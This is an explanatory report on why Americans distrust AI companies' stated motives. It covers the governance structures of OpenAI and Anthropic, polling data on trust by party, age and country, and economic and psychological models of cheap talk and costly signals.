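# Why public trust in AI developers' stated motives is low, and who should govern powerful AI

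## Who develops frontier AI, and what does it mean to distrust their motives?

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, which now write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each has a stated motive, a reason the company or its leader gives publicly for building AI, usually related to the good of humanity. Most people in recent American polls do not trust the companies. Whether that distrust is justified depends on what kind of organisations these are and on what exactly people doubt when they say an AI company acts only in its own interest.

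### What kinds of company they are

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and has Sam Altman as its chief executive, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Under the structure it announced on October 28, 2025, it has a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a for-profit business, OpenAI Group PBC (OpenAI, *Our structure*). According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, the Foundation controls the business, and both share the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks) benefits all of humanity. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) lists three present goals: to build an automated AI researcher, to speed up the economy, and to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI.

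PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Directors of an ordinary company have less room to consider such a purpose. In the Associated Press article *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, rejecting his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders, because he was offering far more than their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation might have had to consider more than the price.

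Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation with no nonprofit parent. Dario Amodei is its chief executive and Daniela Amodei its president. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure a company files before first selling shares to the American public, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters through a single special share.

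The trust's power in a real dispute is less clear. According to Ortutay, the trust elects three of the seven directors and the other shareholders elect three, with the founders in the majority. The trust nominates the seventh, but a committee that the founders will probably control must consent. Gadinis thinks the trust has limited power to hold Anthropic to its mission, since it cannot make everyday decisions and might not be able to remove a majority of the board. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) goes further in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, where he reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

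OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust differ in their financial stakes in the companies. Anthropic designed its trust so that the trustees gain little or nothing when the company prospers. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth rises and falls with OpenAI. Its interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and it provided about $41 million in grants that year. The money belongs to the charity, not its directors, but a charity with such a large stake in one company has a reason to want that company to do well.

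Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are ordinary companies or parts of them. Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis, is part of Google and says it aims to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, wrote in July 2025 that he wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. Musk announced xAI in 2023 with the stated aim of understanding the universe. It has been part of his rocket company, SpaceX, since February 2026. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that SpaceX pitched itself to investors as an AI-focused space company.

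Such aims have no legal force in an ordinary company. Google included its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, and critics have since accused it of abandoning the motto. A public benefit corporation's purpose does have legal force, but less than the name suggests. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society, and a benefit to humanity is much harder to measure than profit. There is also little precedent. The few public benefit corporations already on the stock market, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, were all much smaller than Anthropic, which raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A company's legal form therefore affects what its directors may do, but is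 weak evidence of their motives.

### Why anyone should care what they want

Few Warby Parker customers need to examine the founders' motives, because they can return bad glasses. Frontier AI is different, as its own developers acknowledge. Altman and Pachocki compare it to the arrival of electricity and warn that it could concentrate power in a few companies, governments or individuals. They want an international organisation that could, among other things, slow development when safety work falls behind. Olson (2026) writes in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that Anthropic employees, up to the chief executive, sincerely believe their product has some chance of destroying humanity. It is natural to ask why people with such beliefs keep building AI.

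Outsiders have trouble finding out what motivates AI developers. A company trains and tests its models in private and chooses most of what it publishes about them. Its finances can be obscure too. When OpenAI filed its first confidential papers for a share sale in June 2026, O'Brien noted that it had not yet disclosed how much money it was making. Gadinis expects more openness from companies with listed shares, because securities law requires them to file reports and investors ask questions. But investors ask mostly about their money, and much of what worries the public has little to do with that.

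The law does not make up for what people cannot see. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 and a California statute of 2025 both place some duties on frontier developers. But Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) still lists safe practice "backstopped by law" as something the company is working towards, and Olson judged in September that swift American oversight was unlikely and self-regulation, in which companies write and enforce their own rules, increasingly likely. Daniela Amodei writes in Anthropic's report that she would not expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith, but for now much depends on the discretion of a few executives.

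### What trust consists of

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives a widely used definition of trust as the willingness to make yourself vulnerable to another party because you expect it to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. Under this definition, cooperation and predictability are not enough for trust. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a manager would punish him for cheating her. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but that doesn't lead employees to trust him.

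Mayer and colleagues name three qualities that make a party seem trustworthy. Ability is relevant skill. Benevolence is a wish to do good to the trusting person, apart from any profit. Integrity means holding to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, and people judge it by evidence such as past conduct, what others report, and whether deeds match words. A firm that always and openly put profit above everything would be consistent, but someone who rejects that principle would not credit it with integrity. Aristotle's *Rhetoric* gives a similar list, attributing a speaker's credibility to intelligence, character and goodwill.

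Trust in a developer's skill, benevolence and integrity can vary separately. A programmer who regularly gives Claude or ChatGPT a day's work and uses most of the result may trust the skill of the people who built the model, but doubt that the company would delay its next model for six months over bad safety tests if a rival were about to release one. She may think the company cares more about its market share than about the people a bad model could hurt, which is a doubt about benevolence. Or she may expect the company to break a promise to wait, which is a doubt about integrity. Her good experience with the model's code doesn't resolve either doubt.

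Mayer and colleagues' model describes trust between two people in an organisation, so it fits a company and the public less neatly. They propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, because reputation and third parties supply some evidence of it, and that benevolence matters more as the two people get to know each other. Hardly anyone gets to know Altman or Amodei. Most people probably never move past the early stage, and judge developers by what they hear about whether their actions match their words.

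The political scientist Russell Hardin (2004) argues in *Internet Capital* that I trust you when I am fairly sure that you value our relationship enough to want it to continue, and so have reasons of your own to look after my interests. In his term, you "encapsulate" my interests in yours, which you can do without being benevolent.

An AI company can partly pass this test with its customers, because it wants them to renew their subscriptions and so has a reason to care whether the product serves them. But it may have no relationship it wants to keep with someone who loses their job to the model, or whom a stranger defrauds with the model's help. Hardin recognized that nobody can have vast numbers of such relationships, so this kind of trust cannot govern our dealings with everyone. People therefore turn to other arrangements, such as a professional body that vouches for a doctor's competence.

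Some philosophers object that Hardin describes reliability, not trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the case of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he likes to daydream about them. He wants the relationship to last and serves most of their interests, yet the women would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew his reason. The philosopher Annette Baier held that such cases lack goodwill. A person I trusted to act out of goodwill can betray me, whereas an alarm clock I merely rely on can only disappoint me. One problem with her view is that we seem to trust strangers without assuming they wish us well. But it helps explain why some people would still mind an AI company's motives even if its products never failed them.

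### Four meanings of "only in it for themselves"

A person who says this about AI leaders might have any of four situations in mind, and they call for different evidence.

A leader might be lying when he says that he builds AI for humanity, knowing that he builds it for money, fame or power. Mayer and colleagues, drawing on early research on persuasion, note that people tend to think a speaker less trustworthy when he has something to gain by lying. The head of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars has plenty to gain. That is a reason to check what he says, but it does not show that he is lying, because an honest person in the same job would gain just as much from saying the same words.

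A developer might have mixed motives. Olson reports that when Dario Amodei proposed new AI rules in September 2026, the investor Gavin Baker said that Amodei was surely sincere and that the proposals would also be good for his business in the long run. Amodei's proposals can be both. In a sense, the law requires mixed motives of a public benefit corporation, since its directors must serve both shareholders and a public purpose. Private motives can also include influence as well as money. Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and if they do, they will have shown that they were not in it to keep the money, but a person can give away a fortune and still enjoy having influence.

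Self-deception is harder to spot than lying, because the person believes what they are saying. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay about "echo chambers" in Silicon Valley, where people really think that what they are doing is good for humanity. She added that someone immersed in that environment might not even ask the right questions about what a public benefit is. People who own part of a company also have a financial reason to believe that the world needs it to win, though that belief could still be correct.

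Even a leader with sincere motives might do much of what a cynic would do, because of the pressures of his position. Altman and Pachocki write that the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape". At the turn of 2025, OpenAI explained in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that it again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted conventional shares. Kreps wonders whether American companies will loosen their models' safeguards as they face Chinese rivals whose models will answer almost anything. On Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic will not slow its frontier work unilaterally, and claims that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate its own research.

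That overlap makes it hard for outsiders to tell the four apart. In September 2026, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public that year because safety and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) should come first (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). But in June the company had said that a listing might take a while because some things it wanted to do were easier for a private company, and an analyst quoted by O'Brien called it a "precarious moment", with OpenAI losing its early lead to Google and Anthropic. The delay could reflect a sincere concern for safety, a business calculation, or some of each, and we cannot tell which from the announcement alone.

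The difference still matters because each problem needs a different remedy. If a leader is lying, a more honest successor would help. If the problem is competition, a new leader would help much less, because he would face the same pressure, and a rule that binds every rival might work better. If leaders are deceiving themselves, neither honesty nor new rules are enough unless someone outside their circle can see the evidence and say that the company is wrong.

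### Trust is not trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the person being trusted or distrusted. Polls measure the attitude, so low trust in AI companies does not by itself show that they are untrustworthy.

Some causes of this low trust have little to do with the companies' conduct. People differ in their general readiness to trust. Mayer and colleagues treat this readiness as a stable trait that matters most when someone knows little about the other party, and many people know little about, say, Anthropic. Some may dislike big technology firms in general, or AI itself. Others may not trust a company simply because they have no view of it, which is different from accusing it of anything.

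People can also be right to withhold trust from a company that deserves it. Philosophers distinguish justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in someone who really is trustworthy. If an AI company's leaders are sincere and would give up a fortune to keep their promises, but the public cannot see evidence of this, a careful person does not yet have good reason to rely on them.

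## How low is public trust in AI companies and their leaders?

About three quarters of Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults from September 30, 45% said they had no trust at all in these leaders, 29% said "not so much", 21% said some, and 3% said a lot. Other pollsters' results vary widely, and in one survey more people trusted OpenAI than distrusted it. Much of the variation comes from what the pollsters asked and whether people could answer that they didn't know.

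### What the pollsters asked

The lowest figure comes from an AI company's own survey. Anthropic (2026) had YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, and 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how to develop and use AI. That was the lowest share for any institution in the survey, compared with 19% for state and local government, 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts.

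This question is about authority. Someone can think well of Anthropic and still not want it to decide how everyone else will live with AI, just as a homeowner can trust her builder and still want the city to inspect the wiring. The remaining 85% also includes people who answered "don't know" or skipped the question, so it isn't the share who distrust the companies.

Anthropic had reason to want a better number than 15%, so it is unlikely to have skewed the result in its own favor. But low trust in companies to decide alone also makes it easier to justify the policy proposals Anthropic promoted in the same post, including mandatory independent safety testing. YouGov drew the sample from an online panel, which leaves out people who are rarely online, and a larger sample doesn't fix that. The stated margin of error of 0.6 points covers only random error.

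Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, covered conduct instead. In it, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Slightly more, 67%, lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Companies therefore did slightly better than the government here, after doing slightly worse in Anthropic's survey. The two results are compatible, because a person can expect Congress to write bad rules and still think Congress should decide.

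In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, 27% of respondents trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. The question covers businesses of every kind, including banks that screen loan applications with AI, so it is weaker evidence about trust in frontier AI companies.

Distrust was already high in 2023, when 82% of voters in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. Trusting executives to do that requires more confidence in them than Quinnipiac's question did, so Quinnipiac's lower figure of 74% in 2026 does not mean that trust has grown.

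### Questions about motives

"Responsibly" covers both skill and intentions. Someone who thinks OpenAI means well but releases products too early could give the same answer as someone who thinks its leaders are lying. A few pollsters have asked more directly about motives.

For the March 2026 edition of *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the Quinnipiac University Poll telephoned 1,397 randomly selected adults and asked whether the people or organisations leading AI development represented their interests. 5% thought so, 47% thought not (up from 37% in April 2025), and 46% didn't know enough to say. The question comes close to measuring trust in Hardin's sense, which depends on shared interests, but it doesn't measure whether people think AI leaders are honest. A translator who expects to lose her job to AI could answer that Sam Altman does not represent her interests and still believe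 everything he says about curing diseases.

In a University of Wisconsin-Madison survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, 29% agreed that generative AI systems "are designed to operate with the public's best interest", about 42% disagreed, and the rest took neither side (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*). Because the question mentions the systems and not their makers, the answers may partly reflect how well the systems work.

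The most direct evidence on motives comes from a May 2026 survey of 1,048 adults by the polling company Morning Consult, included in *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026). Given a list of statements about American AI companies, 31% of respondents agreed that the companies prioritise profit over the public good, while only 13% agreed that they are sincerely interested in limiting the potential harms of their products. Just 12% agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy. But only 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, so at least 60% agreed with neither statement about the leaders.

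Few people agreed with each statement on this list. Only 24% agreed that AI products help people do their jobs more effectively, and many more would probably agree if asked about it on its own. The percentages therefore probably understate agreement with every statement, and comparing the statements is more useful. More than twice as many people saw a preference for profit as saw a sincere interest in limiting harm, though a company can have both.

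There is less evidence on honesty. Fortune (2025) reported on a survey by the communications firm Edelman, in which people trusted "someone like me" about twice as much as a chief executive or government leader to tell the truth about AI. That result applies to chief executives in general, most of whom don't run AI companies. Johnson (2026), in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, writes that most American voters do not trust AI companies' leaders to make decisions in society's best interests, which is closer to a judgment of benevolence than of honesty. Respondents in these surveys were not asked whether they thought the leaders were lying, fooling themselves or giving in to competition. The polls do support the weaker claim that few Americans believe AI's leaders are on their side.

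### People with no opinion

Many Americans have no opinion of particular AI companies. Morning Consult regularly asks people whether they trust named brands to do the right thing, and lets them answer that they don't know or have no opinion. In March and April 2026, according to Laughlin, 44% gave that answer about OpenAI, 73% about Anthropic and 80% about xAI. More people trusted than distrusted OpenAI (32% to 23%) and Anthropic (17% to 9%), while slightly more people distrusted xAI than trusted it.

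These numbers are hard to reconcile with Quinnipiac's 74%. One likely reason is that a brand name reminds people of a product, and a person may trust "OpenAI" because they find ChatGPT useful for recipes. The phrase "the leaders of AI companies" is more likely to remind them of rich men in the news. The other reason is the option to give no opinion. Almost everyone in Quinnipiac's September poll picked a level of trust, but when Quinnipiac let people say in March that they didn't know enough to answer, nearly half did.

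A poll of young adults probably has the same problem. CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked 1,088 people whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (Lahiri, 2026) reports that a majority distrusted each of the nine. Distrust was lowest for Satya Nadella of Microsoft, at 65%, and highest for Alex Karp of the data-analysis company Palantir, at 81%. About 75% distrusted Dario Amodei and Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company, Alphabet. According to TechSpot, the respondents were all between 18 and 34, and 35% of them trusted Nadella. That 35% and the 65% who distrusted him add up to 100%, so the published results have no category for people without a view.

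Three quarters of young adults distrusted Amodei in the same year that about three quarters of all adults had no opinion of his company. Young people may follow AI more closely than their parents do, but it is unlikely that so many had formed a judgement of Amodei himself. Many were probably giving their opinion of technology bosses in general.

A survey of about 1,800 people published by Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group opposed to the power of large technology companies, fits this reading. It found that 26% had a favourable opinion of Altman, 30% had an unfavourable one and 44% had none. Mark Zuckerberg has been famous for much longer, and only 18% had no opinion of him, while 49% had an unfavourable one. An advocacy group's polls deserve some suspicion, but this group presumably hoped to find more hostility to Altman than it did.

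Distrust of AI leaders in general is therefore widespread, but firm distrust of a particular leader or company is much less common. People without a firm opinion may still respond to what a company does.

### Party, age and experience

Republicans and Democrats used to distrust AI companies about equally, but Democrats now distrust them more. In 2024, Pew Research Center found that 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026, the Republican share had fallen to 53% and the Democratic share had risen to 65%. Morning Consult's tracking shows Democrats' trust in AI brands falling from October 2025 while Republicans' trust held steady. John Gerzema, chief executive of The Harris Poll, told Axios (2026) that AI firms other than Anthropic had all shifted to the right, after a decade in which the public saw big technology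 companies as more left-leaning.

Republicans have also overtaken Democrats in their confidence in AI itself. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were. The survey used a non-random online sample, but the shift is large and consistent with the one Pew found.

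Much of the partisan gap in trust in AI companies may have little to do with AI. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* reports that Republicans were 13 points more confident than Democrats in American institutions on average in June 2026, which is close to the 12-point gap Pew found over AI companies. Gallup connects its gap to Donald Trump's second term. Republicans also trusted businesses with AI more than Democrats or independents did in Gallup's survey with Bentley University, but only 35% of Republicans trusted them, down from 41% a year earlier.

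Trust also varies by age, though the pattern depends on the question. In the same survey, trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% among adults under 30 in a year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Morning Consult measures net trust, the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. AI brands averaged 4 points among Generation Z (the youngest adults), 18 among millennials and 9 among baby boomers. Yet in Quinnipiac University Poll's March survey, millennials were the generation most likely to say that AI's leaders do not represent their interests, with 56% saying so and only 3% saying the leaders do.

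Trust splits similarly by income. In Morning Consult's May survey, people earning at least $100,000 gave AI companies a net score of +11 for using AI responsibly, while those earning under $50,000 gave them -22. On Quinnipiac's question about interests, answers hardly differed by income. A well-paid 35-year-old can apparently like the products and trust the companies to use AI responsibly without thinking that the people in charge have her interests at heart.

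The evidence on heavy users and well-informed people seems to conflict. About 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and at home in late 2025, and Anthropic found that they trusted AI companies more than the general public did. But they also trusted every other institution Anthropic asked about more, and they were disproportionately young, male, urban and university-educated. Perhaps using AI often increases people's trust in AI companies, or perhaps more trusting people adopt AI first.

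In Quinnipiac's March poll, by contrast, 64% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI thought its leaders did not represent their interests, compared with 29% of those who said they knew hardly anything. This gap mostly reflects how many people had an opinion, since 69% of the least informed had no view, compared with 27% of the best informed. Among people with a view, about 12% of the best informed thought the leaders did represent their interests, compared with 3% of the least informed, though the second figure is based on a handful of respondents.

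People are also poor judges of how much they know about AI. The researchers at Rutgers asked 5,154 adults to mark twelve statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate. Daily users got 49% right, compared with 48% for everyone, even though 82% of daily users said they understood the basics. People's claims to know a lot about AI therefore reflect their confidence as well as their knowledge.

Americans are using chatbots more, but their trust in AI brands has not risen steadily. About half of Americans used chatbots in April 2026, up from 31% two years earlier, according to Laughlin. Average net trust in ten leading AI brands peaked at about 12 points in October 2025 and had fallen to 8.5 by April. Google's Gemini was the only brand to gain much over the year, while xAI lost the most.

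### Rich and English-speaking countries

Morning Consult also measures trust in ChatGPT in 28 countries, and Laughlin concludes that distrust is concentrated in the English-speaking developed world. Net trust averages just under 10 points in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, about 30 points below the average elsewhere. Net trust is 80 in Nigeria, 73 in India and 56 in Brazil.

His own table weakens the conclusion. Trust in ChatGPT is lower in the Netherlands and Sweden, at about 10 points each, than in the United States, at 18. It is also lower in Russia, and only slightly higher in France, Japan, Italy and Germany. Most of the 30-point gap comes from comparing four rich English-speaking countries with a group that includes many poorer ones. The gap shrinks to about 14 points when the four are compared only with the Netherlands, Sweden, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan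 and South Korea, and South Korea, at 47, accounts for a good part of that. Wealth, or something associated with it, seems to matter more than language.

Of the 15 countries for which Laughlin gives changes over the year to April 2026, trust in ChatGPT fell only in the United States, Canada and Australia, all English-speaking. But in Britain it rose by nearly five points, about as much as in France and Germany.

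Surveys of general mood show a similar divide. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries, in which people in North America and Europe were generally less excited and more nervous about AI products than people in much of Asia. Even in Singapore, which is rich and uses English widely, people reported more excitement than nervousness. Of all the people surveyed, Singaporeans trusted their own government most to regulate AI and Americans trusted theirs least, so attitudes to AI may partly depend on attitudes to whoever is in charge.

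Online surveys can exaggerate these differences. The AI Index also draws on a University of Melbourne survey of workers in 47 countries, and notes that the survey's Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general. The Melbourne researchers still found differences between countries after accounting for age and education, so the samples probably don't fully explain them. In all 28 countries, including the United States, more people trusted ChatGPT than distrusted it, but trusting ChatGPT is very different from trusting the motives of the people who run OpenAI.

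### How much of the distrust is about AI?

Americans distrust many large organisations, so some of their distrust of AI companies would exist whatever those companies made. In June 2026, 20% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies, according to Gallup (2026). The figure was 17% for big business in general, 28% for banks and 9% for Congress. It was 67% for small business, which suggests that people object to size and power more than to the profit motive.

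The best comparison comes from a May poll in which Morning Consult asked the same people the same question about different industries and the federal government. AI companies scored -14 for using AI responsibly, compared with -18 for large technology companies, -11 for retailers, -7 for banks and -28 for the federal government. The gap between AI companies and large technology companies could easily be chance in a sample of about a thousand. On this evidence, people trust AI companies about as much as other big technology companies and somewhat less than banks.

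Among people who have heard of the brands, AI is the tenth most distrusted of the 198 brand categories that Morning Consult tracks. Tobacco ranks first, and AI is close to cryptocurrency, prescription medicines and social media. AI has little of the goodwill that Americans have long had towards computers. In 2025, 59% viewed the computer industry positively, almost level with farming at the top of 25 industries, according to Gallup's *Farming, Computer, Restaurant Industries Lead U.S. Ratings*. However, people asked about the "computer industry" may think of laptops rather than companies that want their data.

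General distrust of big technology companies therefore seems to explain much of the distrust of AI companies. But AI may also be adding to that general distrust. Confidence in large technology companies was 32% when Gallup first asked about them in 2020, and it has fallen steadily since. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Americans with very little or no confidence in them rose from 32% to 41%, and no other institution in the survey had a comparable rise. Google, Meta and Microsoft were putting AI into products that hundreds of millions of people already used, so many Americans may no longer separate their opinion of big technology companies from their opinion of AI.

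## Why do people doubt what the leaders say about their motives?

In April 2026, YouGov had an AI interviewer ask 1,184 American adults what they would say if they could speak directly to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies. YouGov sorted the answers into 13 themes, and 32% of respondents raised corporate responsibility and trust, a theme that includes developers' intentions, their profit motives and how openly they explain their products. One woman aged 25 to 34 wanted the companies to have no part in writing the rules for AI, because "I do not trust them to make decisions not influenced by profits".

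The interviews are better evidence of the reasons people give than of how common each reason is. The participants volunteered and do not represent the country, and people willing to chat with an AI about AI probably like it more than most people do. The theme is also much broader than profit, so fewer than 32% may have mentioned profit. The opening question was about company leaders, which made the companies' conduct an obvious subject. Even so, 63% talked about AI's everyday uses, mostly warmly, and 29% talked about work and the economy.

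A few weeks earlier, 1,087 adults had recorded spoken answers for Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026). Most had little to say about particular AI companies. Those with opinions tended to judge the companies on their ethics, their handling of personal data, and whether they put profit before the public good. When asked whether they trusted Elon Musk to manage the risks of AI, several pointed out, unprompted, that he was building the technology he warned about.

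Only one of these polls asked directly about sincerity, and it asked about the leaders' warnings rather than their motives. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico in mid-September. About half thought that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important. In a Quinnipiac University poll two weeks later, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If both polls are roughly right, at least about a quarter of Americans think the warnings are sincere but distrust the leaders anyway, perhaps because they doubt the leaders' reasons for building AI.

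### Discounting a generous motive

In the early 1970s, the social psychologist Harold Kelley described the discounting principle, which holds that people give less weight to one possible cause of an act when they can see another plausible cause. A stranger's compliment on your coat is better evidence that he likes it than the same compliment from a shop assistant who earns commission on the sale. Similarly, when a chief executive with billions of dollars in shares says he is building AI to cure diseases, listeners give less weight to that motive because the shares are enough to explain why he is building it.

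Kelley also described the reverse effect, in which people do something despite an obvious disadvantage to themselves and observers become more confident in the motive that still explains the act. In a 1966 experiment, the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read arguments from a convicted criminal. He was persuasive when he argued for stronger courts, but had little influence when he argued for weaker ones, which would have benefited him.

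This may be why more people believe the leaders' warnings than trust the leaders. Any seller would say that their product will benefit everyone, but saying that it might kill everyone seems a strange way to sell it. Still, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes critics who hear hypocrisy or fear-based marketing when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development. It also gives an innocent explanation, that the companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them and are often warning about progress that nobody outside can see. That may well be true, but people outside the companies have no way to check it.

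Discounting also has a limit. Learning that a founder wants to be rich can cancel the evidence that he cares about humanity without being evidence that he doesn't. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that he cares about humanity and, independently, a 50% chance that he wants to be rich. Suppose too that he would start an AI company if he had either motive, but not if he had neither. When he starts one, you can rule out the possibility that he has neither motive, so the chance that he cares rises to 67%. If you then learn that he does want to be rich, the chance that he cares falls back to 50%, where it was before he started the company.

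To go below 50%, you would need another reason, such as a broken promise or a belief that people who want money usually care less about others. Many people probably hold that belief, and it may be partly true, but it is a separate claim that a founder's shareholding does not prove.

### Why words carry little information

Economists reach a similar result by asking what a listener can learn from a speaker with different interests. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied what economists call cheap talk, where one party knows something, another has to make a decision, and the first can say anything without penalty.

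Suppose an AI company knows how safe its new model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The public decides how much freedom to give the company, on the same scale, and wants it to match the model's safety. The company always wants 0.1 more than that. If the public believed whatever number the company gave, the company would overstate the model's safety by 0.1. The public would expect this and subtract 0.1, which would give the company a reason to add more. The public therefore couldn't use the company's exact claims to judge how safe the model is.

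A vaguer claim can still be credible. In this example, the company can credibly say only whether the model's safety is above or below 0.3. If it says "below", the public grants 0.15, the middle of the lower range, and if it says "above", the public grants 0.65. A company whose model is at 0.2 wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "below". But such claims are credible only when the two sides want nearly the same thing. If the company wants at least 0.25 more than the public would choose, the public can learn nothing from what it says about safety.

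Statements about motives are even harder to make credible. The company in the example tells the truth because a lie would get it more freedom than it wants, but a chief executive probably has no similar reason to avoid seeming more sincere than he is. An insincere leader wants people to believe in his good intentions at least as much as a sincere one does, so both will say much the same thing.

A leader's claim that he wants to benefit the public is weak evidence of sincerity if insincere leaders make it almost as often as sincere ones. In a hypothetical group of 200 AI leaders, 100 are sincere about wanting this and 100 are not, so a leader picked at random has a 50% chance of being sincere. If 95 of the sincere leaders and 90 of the insincere ones make the claim, the chance that a leader who makes it is sincere is 95 in 185, or about 51%.

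Now suppose that 40 of the sincere leaders, but only 5 of the insincere ones, would give up a very profitable product because it is unsafe. A leader who does this has a 40 in 45, or 89%, chance of being sincere. An act like this, which a sincere person is much more likely to take because it requires a sacrifice, is called a costly signal. The table also shows the result for a sceptic who initially thinks that only 10% of AI leaders are sincere.

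| What the leader does | Sincere leaders who do it | Insincere leaders who do it | Chance he is sincere, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says he wants to benefit the public | 95% | 90% | 51% | 10% |
| Does not say so | 5% | 10% | 33% | 5% |
| Takes the costly act | 40% | 5% | 89% | 47% |
| Does not take it | 60% | 95% | 39% | 7% |

Professing good intentions gains a leader almost no trust, but staying silent would make him look worse, which helps explain why nearly every AI company has a stated mission. Repeating the mission doesn't help either, because a leader who would state it insincerely once would do so a hundred times. The last row shows that not having taken the costly act is fairly weak evidence that a leader is insincere, since most of the sincere leaders in the example never take it.

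Even an expensive act is evidence of a leader's sincerity only to the extent that a sincere leader is more likely to take it than an insincere one. If a $50 million donation wins a company favourable rules worth billions, an insincere leader will make it too, so observers learn nothing about his motives from it. The more a leader stands to gain from being trusted, the more he has to sacrifice to convince anyone.

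There is some evidence that people respond to such sacrifices. Slingshot Strategies told respondents that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and that the Department of War had then blacklisted it and signed a deal with OpenAI. People from both parties praised the refusal, and some took the blacklisting as proof that Anthropic had been right. But the question included only what Anthropic lost, not what it might have gained, such as a better reputation with customers, so respondents were given no selfish motive that might have made them doubt the refusal.

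### What the leaders stand to gain

Anthropic's leaders have the best-documented financial stakes, because the company had to disclose them before selling shares to the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, found that each co-founder held between 232 and 244 million shares, or about 1.4% of the company. Each holding was worth about $14 billion at the price investors had paid in the spring, and between $22.5 billion and $23.7 billion at $97, the closing price on the first day of trading in November. The November values do not account for the cost of exercising stock options or any shares the founders sold. A gesture that cost a founder $100 million would take less than half of one per cent of the November value.

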